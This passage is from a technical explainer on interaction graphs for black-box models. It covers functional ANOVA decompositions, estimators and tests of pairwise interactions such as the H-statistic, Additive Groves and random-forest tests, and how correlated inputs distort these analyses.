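Muehlenstaedt and colleagues therefore assume that f is continuous and that the distribution has full support, meaning it gives positive probability to every neighbourhood in the domain. If the sum then matches f with probability one, it matches f everywhere, so any two distributions with independent inputs and full support produce the same edges. Decision trees are not continuous, but two distributions with independent inputs still produce the same edges for a tree if they assign probability zero to the same sets of points.

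An edge can disappear if the input distribution lacks full support. Let f = x₂ · max(x₁, 0). If x₁ ranges from −1 to 1, the inputs interact, because x₂ affects the output only when x₁ is positive. If x₁ ranges from −1 to 0, the output is always zero, so the graph has no edge.

The weight of an edge, like a Sobol index, depends on the input distribution, even when that distribution has full support. For f = x₁x₂ with independent inputs, the interaction component is the product of the two inputs' deviations from their means, so D₁₂ = Var(x₁)Var(x₂). Doubling the standard deviation of x₁ therefore quadruples the weight. The means do not affect D₁₂, but they affect its share of the total variance. If both inputs have mean 0 and variance 1, the interaction accounts for all the variance. If both means are 3 instead, each main effect has variance 9 and the interaction still has variance 1, about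 5 per cent of the total.

In practice, an analyst has to estimate the weights and drop edges below some threshold, so the drawn graph also depends on the distribution, even where the exact graph does not.

### Two functions with the same triangle

An edge does not show whether two inputs interact by themselves or only together with others. For example, if x₁, x₂ and x₃ are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, their product and the sum of their pairwise products both give a graph with an edge between every pair, even though the product has only a three-way interaction and the sum has only pairwise ones.

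| | x₁x₂x₃ | x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₁x₃ |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of each main effect | 0 | 0 |
| Variance of each pairwise component | 0 | 1 |
| Variance of the three-way component | 1 | 0 |
| Weight of each edge | 1 | 1 |
| Total variance | 1 | 3 |
| Weight of each edge as a share of the total | 1 | ⅓ |

The product and the sum have the same graph, a triangle whose edges all have weight 1. For the product, every second-order Sobol index is zero, but all three edges are present because the three-way component contains all three pairs. For the sum, each edge comes from its own pairwise component.

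We can display the sum completely with three surfaces, one for each pair of inputs. For the product, the corresponding surfaces are flat, and the best approximation without a three-way interaction is a constant. Both graphs have the single clique {1, 2, 3}, so the clique theorem gives only "one function of three inputs" in either case, even though the sum can be broken down further into functions of two inputs.

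We can tell these two functions apart by dividing the edge weights by the total variance. The three-way component counts towards all three edges, so the edge weights of the product add up to three times its variance, while those of the sum add up to its variance. For any function of three inputs, we can recover the variance of the three-way component by adding up the edge weights, subtracting the variance not due to main effects, and halving the result.

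With four inputs this method can fail. Consider these two functions of independent inputs with mean 0 and variance 1:

- the four three-way products, each multiplied by √5
- the six pairwise products, each multiplied by √2, plus the four-way product multiplied by √8

Neither function has main effects. In the three-way version, each pair belongs to two products, each with variance 5, so every edge has weight 10, and the total variance is 4 × 5 = 20. In the other version, each edge has weight 2 + 8 = 10, and the total variance is 6 × 2 + 8 = 20. The two graphs are identical, including the weights as shares of the variance.

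As a partial remedy, the software by Fruth and colleagues can draw a second, inner line on each edge for the variance of the pairwise component alone. One of the manual's examples is x₁x₂x₃ + x₂x₃, with inputs between −1 and 1. If the inputs are uniform, the edge between x₂ and x₃ has weight 0.148, of which 0.111 comes from the pairwise component. The other two edges each have weight 0.037 and no pairwise component. The inner lines show how much of each weight comes from larger groups, but in a big clique they may not show which groups.

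Hyperedges, which join three or more nodes, supply this information. We draw a hyperedge around a set of three or more inputs when Hooker's score for the set is positive. The product x₁x₂x₃ has a hyperedge around all three nodes, while the sum of pairwise products has only its three ordinary edges. By the pruning rule, any two or more inputs within a hyperedge also have a positive score as a set, so we only need to draw the sets that are not contained in a larger set with a positive score. By the same argument as for cliques, the function is a sum of functions, one for each of these sets and each isolated input. This split is at least as fine as the one from the cliques.

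We could also draw a hyperedge for each non-zero component, but then the graph would depend on the means of the inputs. If x₃ had mean 1 instead of 0, the product x₁x₂x₃ would also have a pairwise component for x₁ and x₂. The largest sets are the same under both rules. The component for a largest set cannot be zero, because the set's positive score would then have to come from a component for a larger set.

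### Reading the graph

If a node is isolated, the function is additive in that input, but the input can still be the most important one in the model. An input with a small node can also have a large effect through its interactions. In a simulation of piston noise in an engine, Muehlenstaedt and colleagues found one input that was active only through interactions, while the input with the largest main effect had just one edge.

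If the graph splits into separate blocks, the function is a sum of functions, each of a different group of inputs. One test function from Muehlenstaedt and colleagues is the cosine of a weighted sum of x₁, x₂ and x₃ plus the sine of a weighted sum of x₄, x₅ and x₆. Its graph is two separate triangles. To find the function's minimum on a grid with ten values for each input, we can search each block while holding the other block's inputs constant, which takes 2,000 evaluations instead of a million.

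A bridge is an edge whose removal would split a connected part of the graph in two. Muehlenstaedt and colleagues create one by adding the square of a weighted sum of x₃ and x₄ (and a constant) to the previous function. This connects the blocks, but fixing x₃ leaves a function of x₁ and x₂ plus a function of x₄, x₅ and x₆. A grid search can therefore treat the two parts separately for each value of x₃, which takes about 11,000 evaluations.

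By the same reasoning, if a set of nodes separates two parts of the graph, the function is additive across those parts once we fix the inputs in that set. Graphical models have a similar property, but there a missing edge represents conditional independence between random variables. In an interaction graph, it represents additivity of the function and implies nothing about how the inputs are distributed.

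Muehlenstaedt and colleagues suggest using the graph in robust design, where engineers can set some inputs (control factors) but not others (noise factors). If a control factor shares no edge with any noise factor, changing it can shift the output but cannot change how much the output varies with the noise. So to make a product less sensitive to noise, an engineer has to adjust a control factor that shares an edge with a noise factor.

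The graph also gives information about derivatives, which many optimisation methods use. For a smooth function, the derivative with respect to xᵢ depends only on xᵢ and its neighbours in the graph, so the derivative with respect to an isolated input depends on that input alone.

### Graphs with many inputs

With 100 inputs, there are 4,950 possible edges and 161,700 possible three-node hyperedges. Roustant says the total interaction index is useful for about 2 to 20 inputs.

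Removing weak edges can simplify a crowded graph. The best approximation of f without these edges drops every component that contains at least one of the removed pairs. With independent inputs, the variance lost is therefore at most the sum of the removed weights. For example, removing ten edges that each carry 0.1 per cent of the variance loses at most 1 per cent. The loss is smaller than the sum if a higher-order component contributes to several of the removed edges.

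The positions of the nodes can also mislead. By default, the software by Fruth and colleagues places the nodes with a general-purpose layout algorithm, so the distance between two nodes does not measure their interaction. The software can keep the nodes in place when the user changes the threshold, which makes it easier to see which edges have disappeared.

Some tools show interactions without drawing a graph. *ORACLE* (2025) summarises a neural network by its main and pairwise effects, in the style of analysis of variance, and displays them as maps on a grid. Unlike an edge in a graph, a map shows the form of an interaction, but each pair of inputs needs its own map.

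*FINCH* (Kleinau, Preim and Meuschke, 2025) presents a tool that explains one prediction at a time and can include any number of inputs. In the paper's example, a model predicts hourly bicycle rentals, and the prediction to be explained is for a winter weekend. The tool first plots the average prediction for each hour over all the data, which gives a curve with peaks at rush hour. The user can then add the day of the week, and the tool draws a new curve from weekend data only, with a single peak in the afternoon. Adding the season restricts the data to winter weekends. Each step uses only real data points, at least 50 of them, chosen for their similarity to the case being explained.

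These curves are not functional ANOVA components, and they can change shape even if the model has no interactions. In the earlier additive house-price model, with big houses mostly in good locations, the average price gap between big and small houses is 130,000 over all the data but 100,000 among houses in good locations. Size and location do not interact in the model, but the size curve becomes flatter when we add location because the mix of houses in the average changes.

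*Community Detection on Model Explanation Graphs for Explainable AI* (Moradi, 2025) presents a method for models with hundreds or thousands of inputs. The method starts with attributions, numbers that credit each input with part of a single prediction. It joins two inputs if their attributions follow similar patterns across many predictions. A community detection algorithm then divides the graph into modules, so a user can examine a few groups instead of thousands of edges.

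The edges in this graph are not interactions in the functional ANOVA sense either. The recommended default compares the sizes of the attributions and ignores their signs. For the additive function x₁ + x₂, where the inputs are independent random signs, each input's Shapley value (a common type of attribution) is always +1 or −1. The sizes are always equal, so the two inputs have the highest possible similarity even though they don't interact. The function x₁x₂ produces the same similarity. Moradi also offers a version that uses the correlation between signed attributions, which for x₁ + x₂ equals the correlation between the inputs.

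Moradi presents finding correlated groups as a use of the method, and measures joint effects separately, by comparing the effect of removing two modules together with the sum of the effects of removing each alone. Moradi also warns that small changes in the data or settings can change the graph's connections, and recommends repeating the analysis on resampled data to check whether the modules persist.

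Community detection would also work on a FANOVA graph, with total interaction indices as the edge weights. The modules it finds would be approximately additive blocks, and the total weight of the edges between them would be an upper bound on the variance lost by treating the blocks as separate.

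## Estimating and testing the edges

For a black-box model, we have to estimate the total interaction indices from the model's outputs at randomly drawn inputs, then decide which estimates are large enough to draw as edges. If the model was fitted to data, we may also want to know whether the edges reflect the process that generated the data or only the way the model was fitted.

### From model outputs to edge weights

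Muehlenstaedt and colleagues estimate the weight of the edge between xᵢ and xⱼ directly from its definition. They fix the other inputs at randomly drawn values, compute the variance of the interaction in the remaining two-input function, and average over many draws. They compute the interaction variance by subtracting the variance of the main effect of xᵢ from the part of the function's variance that involves xᵢ.

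Each draw requires a new variance calculation. With 100 draws and 500 evaluations per draw, a single pair takes 50,000 evaluations, and a model with ten inputs has 45 pairs.

Liu and Owen published a simpler estimator in 2006. We draw two independent random points, x and z, and evaluate the model four times, taking the remaining inputs from x each time:

Δ = f(xᵢ, xⱼ, rest) − f(xᵢ, zⱼ, rest) − f(zᵢ, xⱼ, rest) + f(zᵢ, zⱼ, rest)

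The estimate is a quarter of the average of Δ² over many draws. Any component without both xᵢ and xⱼ cancels out of Δ. A component that contains both appears four times, and any two of these terms differ in xᵢ, xⱼ or both. Since the component averages to zero over either input, the four terms are uncorrelated, and the square of their sum averages four times the component's variance.

For the pair (x₁, x₃) of the Ishigami function, Δ is 0.1(x₃⁴ − z₃⁴)(sin x₁ − sin z₁). Its square averages 13.50, and a quarter of that is the weight of 3.374 found earlier. For the pair (x₁, x₂), Δ is zero at every draw, so even a small sample gives the correct weight of exactly zero.

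*Total interaction index* compares the Liu and Owen estimator with three others, including the one that fixes the other inputs, on a product of six factors, and finds that it performs best. The paper also proves that this estimator is asymptotically efficient, which means roughly that no estimator using the same kind of sample is more precise when the sample is large. The remaining two estimators add and subtract separately estimated variances, so sampling errors can make the result negative, or positive for a pair that does not interact.

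The pairs can share evaluations. For each draw, we need the output at x, after changing each input, and after changing each pair, which takes 1 + d + d(d − 1)/2 evaluations for d inputs. With ten inputs, this is 56 evaluations for all 45 pairs, instead of 180 if each pair is evaluated separately. One of the subtraction methods, the pick-freeze estimator, needs even fewer. RDocumentation's page for *sobolTIIpf* lists (1 + N) × n evaluations for n draws and describes N as the number of indices. But N only needs to be the number of inputs, because the outputs after changing xᵢ and after changing xⱼ together supply the extra term for the pair. Ten inputs then take 11 evaluations per draw, but the estimates are noisier near zero.

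Even so, a slow simulation may not allow enough evaluations. *Crossed-derivative based sensitivity measures for interaction screening* (Roustant, Fruth and colleagues, 2014) proposes measures that use the mixed second derivatives of the output instead.

An average over all draws also hides where an interaction occurs, but the individual values of Δ can show where in the input space it is strongest. *Interactions and computer experiments* favours combining these finite changes with global averages, and concludes that no single method can always identify the mechanism behind an interaction.

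### Choosing a threshold

Many fitted models contain at least a small amount of every interaction, so drawing an edge for every positive weight would often produce a complete graph. Muehlenstaedt and colleagues draw an edge only if its weight exceeds a fraction δ of the total variance. They suggest a small value such as 0.01, although they use 0.1 for the Ishigami function, whose one interaction accounts for 24 per cent of the variance.

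The manual by Fruth and colleagues recommends looking for a large gap in the sorted weights. In its example with six inputs, nine of the 15 weights are below 0.4 per cent of the variance and the other six are between 2.0 and 4.7 per cent. Any threshold inside this gap gives the same graph of two separate triangles. The nine weak edges total 2.2 per cent, so removing them loses at most that share of the variance. A threshold of 10 per cent would have removed every edge.

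The manual also suggests preferring a small number of cliques, because each clique adds parameters to the Kriging model. This is a reason to expect the simpler graph to predict better, but it isn't evidence that the black-box function lacks the interactions the graph omits.

### Predicting a simulation with the graph

Muehlenstaedt and colleagues evaluated their graphs by the predictions made with them. Standard Kriging assumes that outputs at nearby points are similar. It multiplies one similarity function per input, so a simulation run is informative only about points close to it in every input. The modified version sums one such product per clique, so a run can also improve predictions at points close to it only in one clique's inputs.

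One of their tests adds ten inputs that have no effect to the earlier function, whose graph has two triangles joined by a bridge between x₃ and x₄. They fitted each model to 160 runs and checked it at 1,000 new points. The root mean squared error was 0.2301 for standard Kriging and 0.0436 for a model with the graph's three cliques and a separate clique for each irrelevant input. Pooling the ten irrelevant inputs into one clique with a shared scale reduced the error to 0.0264, the number of covariance parameters from 31 to 13, and the fitting time from 645 to 290 seconds.

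They fitted the models to 100 runs of the piston-noise simulation, which has six inputs. The error on a separate set of only 12 runs fell from 0.1925 to 0.1105. They also predicted each run from the others, and the error fell from 0.0864 to 0.0371. This second check is somewhat optimistic because they had estimated the model's parameters from all the runs, including the one being predicted.

Another of their examples simulates how far sheet metal springs back after forming. The 27 runs covered every combination of three levels of three inputs, and the estimated graph had one edge. On 101 further runs, the modified model was about 20 per cent more precise. *Total interaction index* reports a different sheet-metal simulation, which predicts thinning from three material properties, friction and the force holding the sheet in place. Removing the weak edges left three inputs connected in a triangle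 and the other two isolated, and using this structure reduced the prediction error by 30 per cent.

All of these graphs are estimated from an already fitted model. A slow simulation cannot be run thousands of times, so Muehlenstaedt and colleagues first fit a standard Kriging model, estimate the graph from its predictions, and then use the graph to fit a better model. This is circular, since any interaction the first model misses will also be missing from the graph. They acknowledge that the method works only if the first model has some predictive power. Better predictions on new runs are evidence that the graph is useful as a whole, but they do not confirm each edge.

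The circularity does not arise when we are explaining the fitted model itself. We can evaluate the model as often as we like, and the graph describes it correctly even if the model represents the world inaccurately.

### The H-statistic

Friedman and Popescu proposed a widely used measure of interaction strength, the H-statistic, in *Predictive Learning via Rule Ensembles*. Let Fⱼ, Fₖ and Fⱼₖ be the partial dependence functions of xⱼ, of xₖ and of the pair, each shifted to have mean zero. Then

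H²ⱼₖ = Σ [Fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ) − Fⱼ(xⱼ) − Fₖ(xₖ)]² / Σ Fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)²

where both sums run over the data points. If the pair does not interact, Fⱼₖ = Fⱼ + Fₖ and the statistic is zero.

With independent inputs and many data points, the numerator measures the variance of the pairwise component, and the denominator measures the sum of that variance and the variances of the two main effects. For x₁ and x₃ in the Ishigami function, H² is 3.374/(4.346 + 0 + 3.374), or 0.44. Unlike the total interaction index, H² ignores higher-order components. For the product of three random signs, the numerator and denominator are both zero for every pair. Friedman and Popescu also define a statistic for whether one input interacts with any of the others, which does detect the three-way product.

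The denominator makes H² unstable when neither input matters much. Suppose two irrelevant inputs have accidental main effects with variance 0.001 each and an accidental interaction with variance 0.002, in a model whose total variance is 100. H² is then 0.5, although the interaction accounts for only 0.002 per cent of the total variance. *Supervised Machine Learning Techniques* (2020) warns of this instability and adds that there are no critical values for deciding when H is large enough.

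Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy (2018), in *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure*, fitted an ensemble of trees to simulated data in which x₁ and x₂ interact. The H-statistic did not identify this pair. It was highest for (x₈, x₉) and (x₇, x₁₀), although none of these four variables appears in the true function.

Friedman and Popescu partly anticipated this and suggest dividing by the variance of the whole model if only influential interactions are of interest. With independent inputs, the result is the pair's Sobol index, which is 0.244 for the Ishigami pair and practically zero for the two irrelevant inputs.

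To find out how large H would be by chance, they fit an additive model, add its shuffled residuals back to its predictions, and refit the full model to this artificial data. Repeating this gives the range of H values to expect without any interaction. Sorokina and colleagues tested the procedure on five noise-free data sets from the additive function x₁² + x₂², and it wrongly indicated an interaction in three of them. They also found that H is sensitive to gaps in the data, because partial dependence uses predictions at input combinations that may never occur. For x₁³ + x₂³, H rose from 0.024 to 0.082 after they removed all points where both inputs were positive.

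### Comparing models with and without an interaction

Sorokina and colleagues detect interactions without using partial dependence. They train one model without restrictions and another that cannot use a given interaction, then compare their errors on new data. If the restricted model is clearly worse, the interaction helps predict the outcome. This tests for an interaction in the data, whereas the total interaction index measures an interaction in an existing model.

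It is hard to forbid an interaction without losing other effects. In a decision tree, two inputs can interact only if both appear on the same branch, so banning xⱼ from any branch that already uses xᵢ prevents them from interacting. But if xᵢ appears at the top of the tree, the ban excludes xⱼ from the whole tree, and xⱼ's main effect is lost too. Averaging many such trees does not help much, because most of them will have the same problem.

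Sorokina and colleagues chose Additive Groves, a method that adds up several trees, each trained on the residuals of the others. To forbid an interaction between xᵢ and xⱼ, the program builds each tree twice, once without xᵢ and once without xⱼ, and keeps the better version. Different trees can still use different inputs, so the sum can contain both main effects. They count an interaction as real if the restriction raises the error by more than three standard deviations, which they estimate from ten runs of the unrestricted model.

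Hooker's test function has 11 interacting pairs. Eight remained after x₆ and x₈ were removed because they barely affected the predictions. The method found six of the eight, one of them barely above the threshold, and reported no false interactions. It missed (x₃, x₅) and (x₇, x₁₀), which have little effect because x₅ and x₁₀ vary over a narrow range.

In data on sightings of house finches, the method found a three-way interaction between year, latitude and longitude. An eye disease was spreading slowly through the population during those years, so the effect of location on the number of birds changed over time.

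The comparison can miss interactions when inputs are correlated. If xₖ is almost a copy of xⱼ, a model barred from combining xᵢ with xⱼ can combine xᵢ with xₖ instead without increasing its error. The test of xᵢ with xₖ fails for the same reason, so the graph has neither edge. Sorokina and colleagues therefore remove redundant inputs first, but which of the two inputs they keep depends on the order in which the program considers them.

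### A formal test for random forests

A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. If each tree uses a small random subsample of the data, the predictions at a fixed set of points are approximately normally distributed, with a covariance that we can estimate. *Formal Hypothesis Tests for Additive Structure in Random Forests* (Mentch and Hooker, 2014) uses this result to construct tests with known error rates.

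For two inputs, they choose a grid of test points and take the forest's prediction F̂ᵢⱼ in row i and column j. If the underlying function is additive, then

F̂ᵢⱼ − (mean of row i) − (mean of column j) + (overall mean)

should differ from zero only by chance. The test combines these differences into one statistic, weighting them by the inverse of their estimated covariance. Under additivity, the statistic follows a chi-squared distribution. A 4 × 4 grid has 16 points and 7 parameters for the additive fit, which leaves 9 degrees of freedom and a critical value of 16.92 at the 5 per cent level. When there are other inputs, a further dimension of the grid varies them, and the test subtracts row and column means separately at each of their levels. Its null hypothesis is then the absence of an edge, but only at the grid points.

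Mentch and Hooker simulated data with very little noise from x₁ + x₂, with and without the product x₁x₂. With 250 observations, the test detected the interaction in 95 per cent of the data sets that had it, and falsely detected an interaction in 6.5 per cent of the additive ones. An ordinary regression with a product term detected it every time, but this requires the analyst to know the form of the interaction.

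Noise reduces the test's power. For the function x₁x₂ with inputs between 0 and 1, the test detected the interaction every time when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05, 70 per cent of the time at 0.25, and 8.5 per cent of the time at 0.5. The interaction component has a standard deviation of 0.083, about a sixth of the highest noise level. A missing edge may therefore mean only that the data are too noisy.

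A finer grid can help, but it makes the covariance matrix hard to estimate. Mentch and Hooker address this by projecting the differences onto a few random directions, testing the projections, and averaging the p-values over many repetitions. With a 10 × 10 grid, this raised the detection rate at the highest noise level from 8.5 to 30.5 per cent.

Applied to data on how pollution affects wood thrush populations, the tests supported ornithologists' suspicion that mercury and acid deposition interact (test statistic 41.00, critical value 21.03). They also detected an interaction between soil acidity and the other two pollutants taken together (36.43 against the same critical value).

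The choice of grid matters for any such test. Trees in a random forest fit their training points very closely, so a grid that includes those points can make an interaction appear where none exists. Predictions near the edge of the data are also unreliable. Mentch and Hooker recommend evenly spaced points in the interior of the data.

### Screening many pairs

Training a new model for every pair is slow when there are hundreds of inputs. In 2013, Lou, Caruana and colleagues introduced GA2M, an additive model with selected pairwise terms, and a fast way to select the pairs. The method first fits the main effects and computes the residuals. For each pair, it then splits each input's range in two and checks how well the averages in the four resulting quadrants predict the residuals. This can detect an XOR interaction even though its main effects are flat, but it misses the product of three random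 signs because the average in every quadrant is zero.

Neural interaction detection, from 2017, detects interactions from the weights of a trained neural network. Two inputs can interact only if they feed into the same hidden unit, so the method gives a pair a high score if both have large weights into the same influential unit. But interactions in different units can cancel. For example, a network can compute x₁ + x₂ as max(x₁ + x₂, 0) − max(−x₁ − x₂, 0). Both units combine the two inputs, so the pair gets a positive score although the function is additive.

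*Meta-ANOVA* needs only the model's outputs. It estimates the derivative of the output with respect to an input by making small changes to that input, then measures how much the derivative varies when the other inputs change. If the derivative does not vary, the input has no interactions, and the method removes every larger set that contains it. For the remaining pairs, it does the same with the mixed second derivative to decide which three-way interactions are still possible, and so on for higher orders. With 50 inputs there are 20,875 components of up to three inputs, so this screening can avoid a lot of fitting.

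The screening keeps more sets than necessary. In x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, all four inputs have interactions, so the screening keeps all six pairs, although only two of those pairs interact. A later step has to rank the pairs that were kept.

*Meta-ANOVA* compares methods on ten synthetic functions without noise. It scores each method by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that the method ranks a random interacting pair above a random non-interacting one. A random ranking scores 0.5.

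| Method | What it uses | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| RuleFit (Friedman and Popescu) | an ensemble of rules from trees | 0.764 |
| Additive Groves | restricted and unrestricted tree models | 0.870 |
| Meta-ANOVA | outputs of a neural network | 0.922 |
| Neural interaction detection | weights of a neural network | 0.951 |
| Persistent interaction detection | weights of a neural network | 0.957 |

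The two methods that read network weights did best on average, but they do not work for other kinds of model. Scores also varied widely between functions. Meta-ANOVA, for example, scored 1.000 on five but only about 0.75 on two others. The figures for its competitors come from an earlier paper, so they do not all describe the same trained network.

*SAILS* (Heiß, Herbinger et al., 2026) also starts from small changes in one input, but its method shows the form of each interaction as well. It divides that input's range into intervals. For each data point, it moves the input from one end of its interval to the other and divides the change in the prediction by the interval's width to estimate the slope. For example, the slope of x₁³ + x₂ + 0.5x₁x₂ with respect to x₁ is 3x₁² + 0.5x₂. At a fixed x₁, this slope varies with x₂ only because of the interaction.

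In each interval, SAILS fits an additive model that predicts these slopes from the other inputs. An input whose curve differs significantly from zero interacts with the chosen input. If its curve is the same in every interval, the interaction is linear in the chosen input. If only the height of the curve changes, the interaction is a product of two single-input functions.

Heiß and colleagues tested SAILS on functions of nine inputs with known interactions. When the inputs were independent and all interactions were pairwise, it detected the interacting inputs with very few false positives and classified every interaction type correctly. Detection still worked when some inputs had correlations of about 0.85 with the chosen input, and SAILS did not mistake an irrelevant input with such a correlation for an interacting one. Correlation and higher-order interactions both made it less reliable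 at recognising products, and higher-order interactions did so even for inputs that were not part of them.

The additive fit also limits what SAILS can detect. For the product of three random signs, the slope with respect to x₁ is x₂x₃, which has no additive part, so neither x₂ nor x₃ would show an effect. Heiß and colleagues recommend checking how well the additive models fit the slopes, and this check would reveal the problem.

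Heiß and colleagues also applied SAILS to a model of hourly electricity use in Tetouan, Morocco. Solar radiation interacted with all six other inputs, with p-values from about 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻²⁵⁰. They treat such values as a heuristic, because a model's predictions contain no random noise for the test to measure. With enough data points, even a tiny interaction can have a very small p-value, so the analyst still needs a measure of size, such as the total interaction index, to decide which edges to draw.

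### Graphs learned inside neural networks

Some neural networks for tabular data contain a graph with a node for each input and adjustable weights on the edges. Others use attention, in which the network computes weights that set how much each input's representation draws on every other input. Developers often display both kinds of weights as an explanation of how the inputs interact.

Dubbeldam, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Feature Interactions in Graph-based Tabular Deep Learning*, checked whether the interaction graphs that neural networks learn are correct. They generated ten-variable data sets from known graphs, some with normal distributions and others with non-linear causal models. They then trained four networks (FiGNN, T2G-Former, INCE and FT-Transformer) to predict one variable from the rest, and compared the learned edge weights with the true edges.

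All four networks had an AUROC of about 0.5, no better than guessing, even when trained on up to 100,000 samples. BDgraph, a statistical method for recovering such graphs, scored close to 1 on the normal data and reasonably well on the non-linear data. So at least the normal data contained the information needed to recover the graphs.

When Dubbeldam and colleagues restricted the networks to the true edges, predictions improved for every network except FiGNN. The gain shrank as the number of training samples grew. A network can therefore predict well with a wrong graph, particularly when it has plenty of data.

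However, an edge in these graphs means that two variables remain related when all the others are known, which is conditional dependence and not an interaction in the functional ANOVA sense. In the normally distributed data, the best prediction of the target is a weighted sum of the other variables, so the interaction graph of that prediction has no edges, whatever the dependence graph looks like. The study is good evidence against reading the learned weights as a map of dependence, but it did not test whether they match the non-additive effects in the network's predictions. To find those effects, we can ignore the internal graph and apply the Liu and Owen estimator to the network's outputs.

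## How correlated inputs break the standard decomposition

The Liu and Owen estimator combines the value of xᵢ from one random point with the value of xⱼ from another. If the inputs are independent, the combined point is as typical as the two it came from, but if they are correlated, it may be one that never occurs, such as a very large house with one room. Partial dependence has the same problem because it fixes some inputs and draws the rest regardless of the fixed values.

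Partial dependence equals the conditional expectation when the inputs are independent, so the recursion for the components can use either. With correlated inputs, the two averages differ and give different decompositions of the same function.

### Two decompositions of x₁x₂

Let f = x₁x₂, where both inputs are standard normal (mean 0 and variance 1) and have a correlation of 0.5.

To compute partial dependence on x₁, we fix x₁ and average the output over x₂'s own distribution, which gives x₁ × 0 = 0. The same holds for x₂. The constant is also 0 if we draw both inputs independently. The function therefore has no main effects under partial dependence, and its interaction is x₁x₂ itself.

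The conditional recursion needs three facts about these inputs. Their product averages 0.5, x₂ averages 0.5x₁ when x₁ is known, and x₂² then averages 0.25x₁² + 0.75. The constant is f₀ = 0.5. Fixing x₁ gives

E[f | x₁] = x₁ × 0.5x₁ = 0.5x₁²

so the main effects are

f₁ = 0.5x₁² − 0.5 = 0.5(x₁² − 1) and f₂ = 0.5(x₂² − 1)

Subtracting the constant and both main effects from f leaves the interaction:

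f₁₂ = x₁x₂ − 0.5x₁² − 0.5x₂² + 0.5

With independent inputs, this component would average to zero for every fixed x₁. Here its average is

E[f₁₂ | x₁] = 0.5x₁² − 0.5x₁² − 0.5(0.25x₁² + 0.75) + 0.5 = −0.125(x₁² − 1)

The interaction therefore still contains an effect that we can predict from x₁ alone, because the recursion subtracts some of the output twice. The main effect of x₁ already includes everything that x₁ predicts, but x₁ also predicts part of the main effect of x₂, namely 0.125(x₁² − 1).

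The variances of the components no longer add up to the variance of f either. The two main effects and the interaction each have variance 0.5, for a total of 1.5, while f has variance 1.25. Dividing each component's variance by the variance of f would give shares that add up to 120 per cent. The generalized functional ANOVA avoids the double subtraction by solving for all the components together.

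### What happens to an additive function

Conditional averaging can also produce an interaction where there is none. Iwasawa and Matsumori (2024), in *Interaction Decomposition of a Prediction Function*, consider f = x₁ + x₂, where x₂ equals x₁ plus independent noise of the same variance. Given x₁, the average value of x₂ is x₁, so the conditional main effect of x₁ is 2x₁ instead of x₁. The main effect of x₂ is likewise 1.5x₂ instead of x₂. For the components to add up to f, the interaction term has to be −x₁ − 0.5x₂. A graph drawn from these components would have an edge between x₁ and x₂, even though they do not interact in f.

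Partial dependence gives the correct main effects, x₁ and x₂, and no interaction. More generally, Iwasawa and Matsumori prove that a decomposition built from partial dependence assigns no joint component to inputs that do not interact jointly.

The components produced by partial dependence can still be impure when there are three or more inputs. Suppose f = x₁x₂x₃, with x₁ and x₂ as before, x₃ independent of both, and all means zero. When we fix x₃, partial dependence samples x₁ and x₂ jointly, so their correlation remains. If x₁ has variance 1, the product x₁x₂ averages 1 and the main effect of x₃ is x₃. When we fix x₁ and x₃, the average over x₂ is 0 everywhere. Subtracting the main effects leaves an interaction term for x₁ and x₃ of −x₃, which depends on only one input.

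The H-statistic uses the same subtraction. For x₁ and x₃ in this example, its numerator is positive and its denominator is zero. Iwasawa and Matsumori correct the decomposition by subtracting the main effects of the two-input surface instead of those of the original function. A flat surface has no main effects, so nothing is subtracted from it.

### Predictions where there are no data

Even with the correction, partial dependence still uses predictions at unrealistic points. Hooker pointed out in 2007 that common diagnostics can put too much weight on a function's behaviour in regions of very low probability. The model has little or no training data there, so its output is extrapolation and may not be sensible even if the model is accurate on real cases.

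*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model whose inputs include sex and pregnancy. To assess the effect of pregnancy, these methods evaluate the model for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women.

Drawing strongly correlated inputs independently produces many points that are rare in the real distribution. For example, if two standard normal inputs have a correlation of 0.9, fewer than four points in a million have the first input above 1 and the second below −1. When the inputs are drawn independently, about 2.5 per cent of points do.

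Hooker and Mentch tested the consequences mainly on permutation importance, which is the increase in a model's error when one input's values are shuffled among the rows of the data. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) show in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* that, for squared error and a model that predicts perfectly, permutation importance is twice the variance that the total index measures, when that variance is computed as if the shuffled input were independent of the other inputs.

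Hooker and Mentch simulated an outcome as a weighted sum of ten inputs plus a little noise. The first five inputs had weight 1, the sixth had weight 0, and the last four had weights 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. Every input was uniform between 0 and 1, and all were independent except x₁ and x₂, which were linked by a Gaussian copula with a correlation of either 0 or 0.9. They fitted a random forest, a neural network and a linear regression to 2,000 observations, and averaged the importance ranks over repeated simulations.

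Without correlation, all three models ranked the inputs correctly. With a correlation of 0.9, the forest and the neural network ranked x₁ and x₂ above the three other inputs with the same weight, and often above the input with weight 1.2. The linear regression still ranked the inputs correctly, because a linear fit stays correct outside the data when the true function is linear. In a further test with lower weights for x₁ and x₂, more data reduced the error but did not eliminate it at high correlations, even with 5,000 observations.

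A smaller simulation shows where the error comes from. The outcome was x₁ plus noise, and x₂ had no effect but was strongly correlated with x₁. Where there were data, the forest's predictions depended almost entirely on x₁. In the two empty corners, where one input is high and the other low, each tree extended its predictions from one of the neighbouring regions that had data. Some trees' predictions there therefore matched the value of x₂ rather than x₁, which made the irrelevant input appear to matter. Neural networks had a different problem. The predictions of 100 networks trained in the same way varied much more in the empty corners than near the data.

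The empty corners can also add edges to an interaction graph. A function that depends on x₂ only in those corners cannot be additive, so an estimator that draws the inputs independently would find an interaction between x₁ and x₂. The resulting edge would describe the forest correctly, but it would reflect the forest's behavior in regions where real cases almost never occur.

Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the ten-input test and found a less uniform pattern. Shuffling inflated the importance of x₁ and x₂ for the forest, but for the neural network, which explained about 99 per cent of the variance on new data, the values stayed close to those for independent inputs. On Boston house-price data, shuffling affected the forest least. A forest's prediction is an average of outcomes it was trained on, so it can't fall outside their range.

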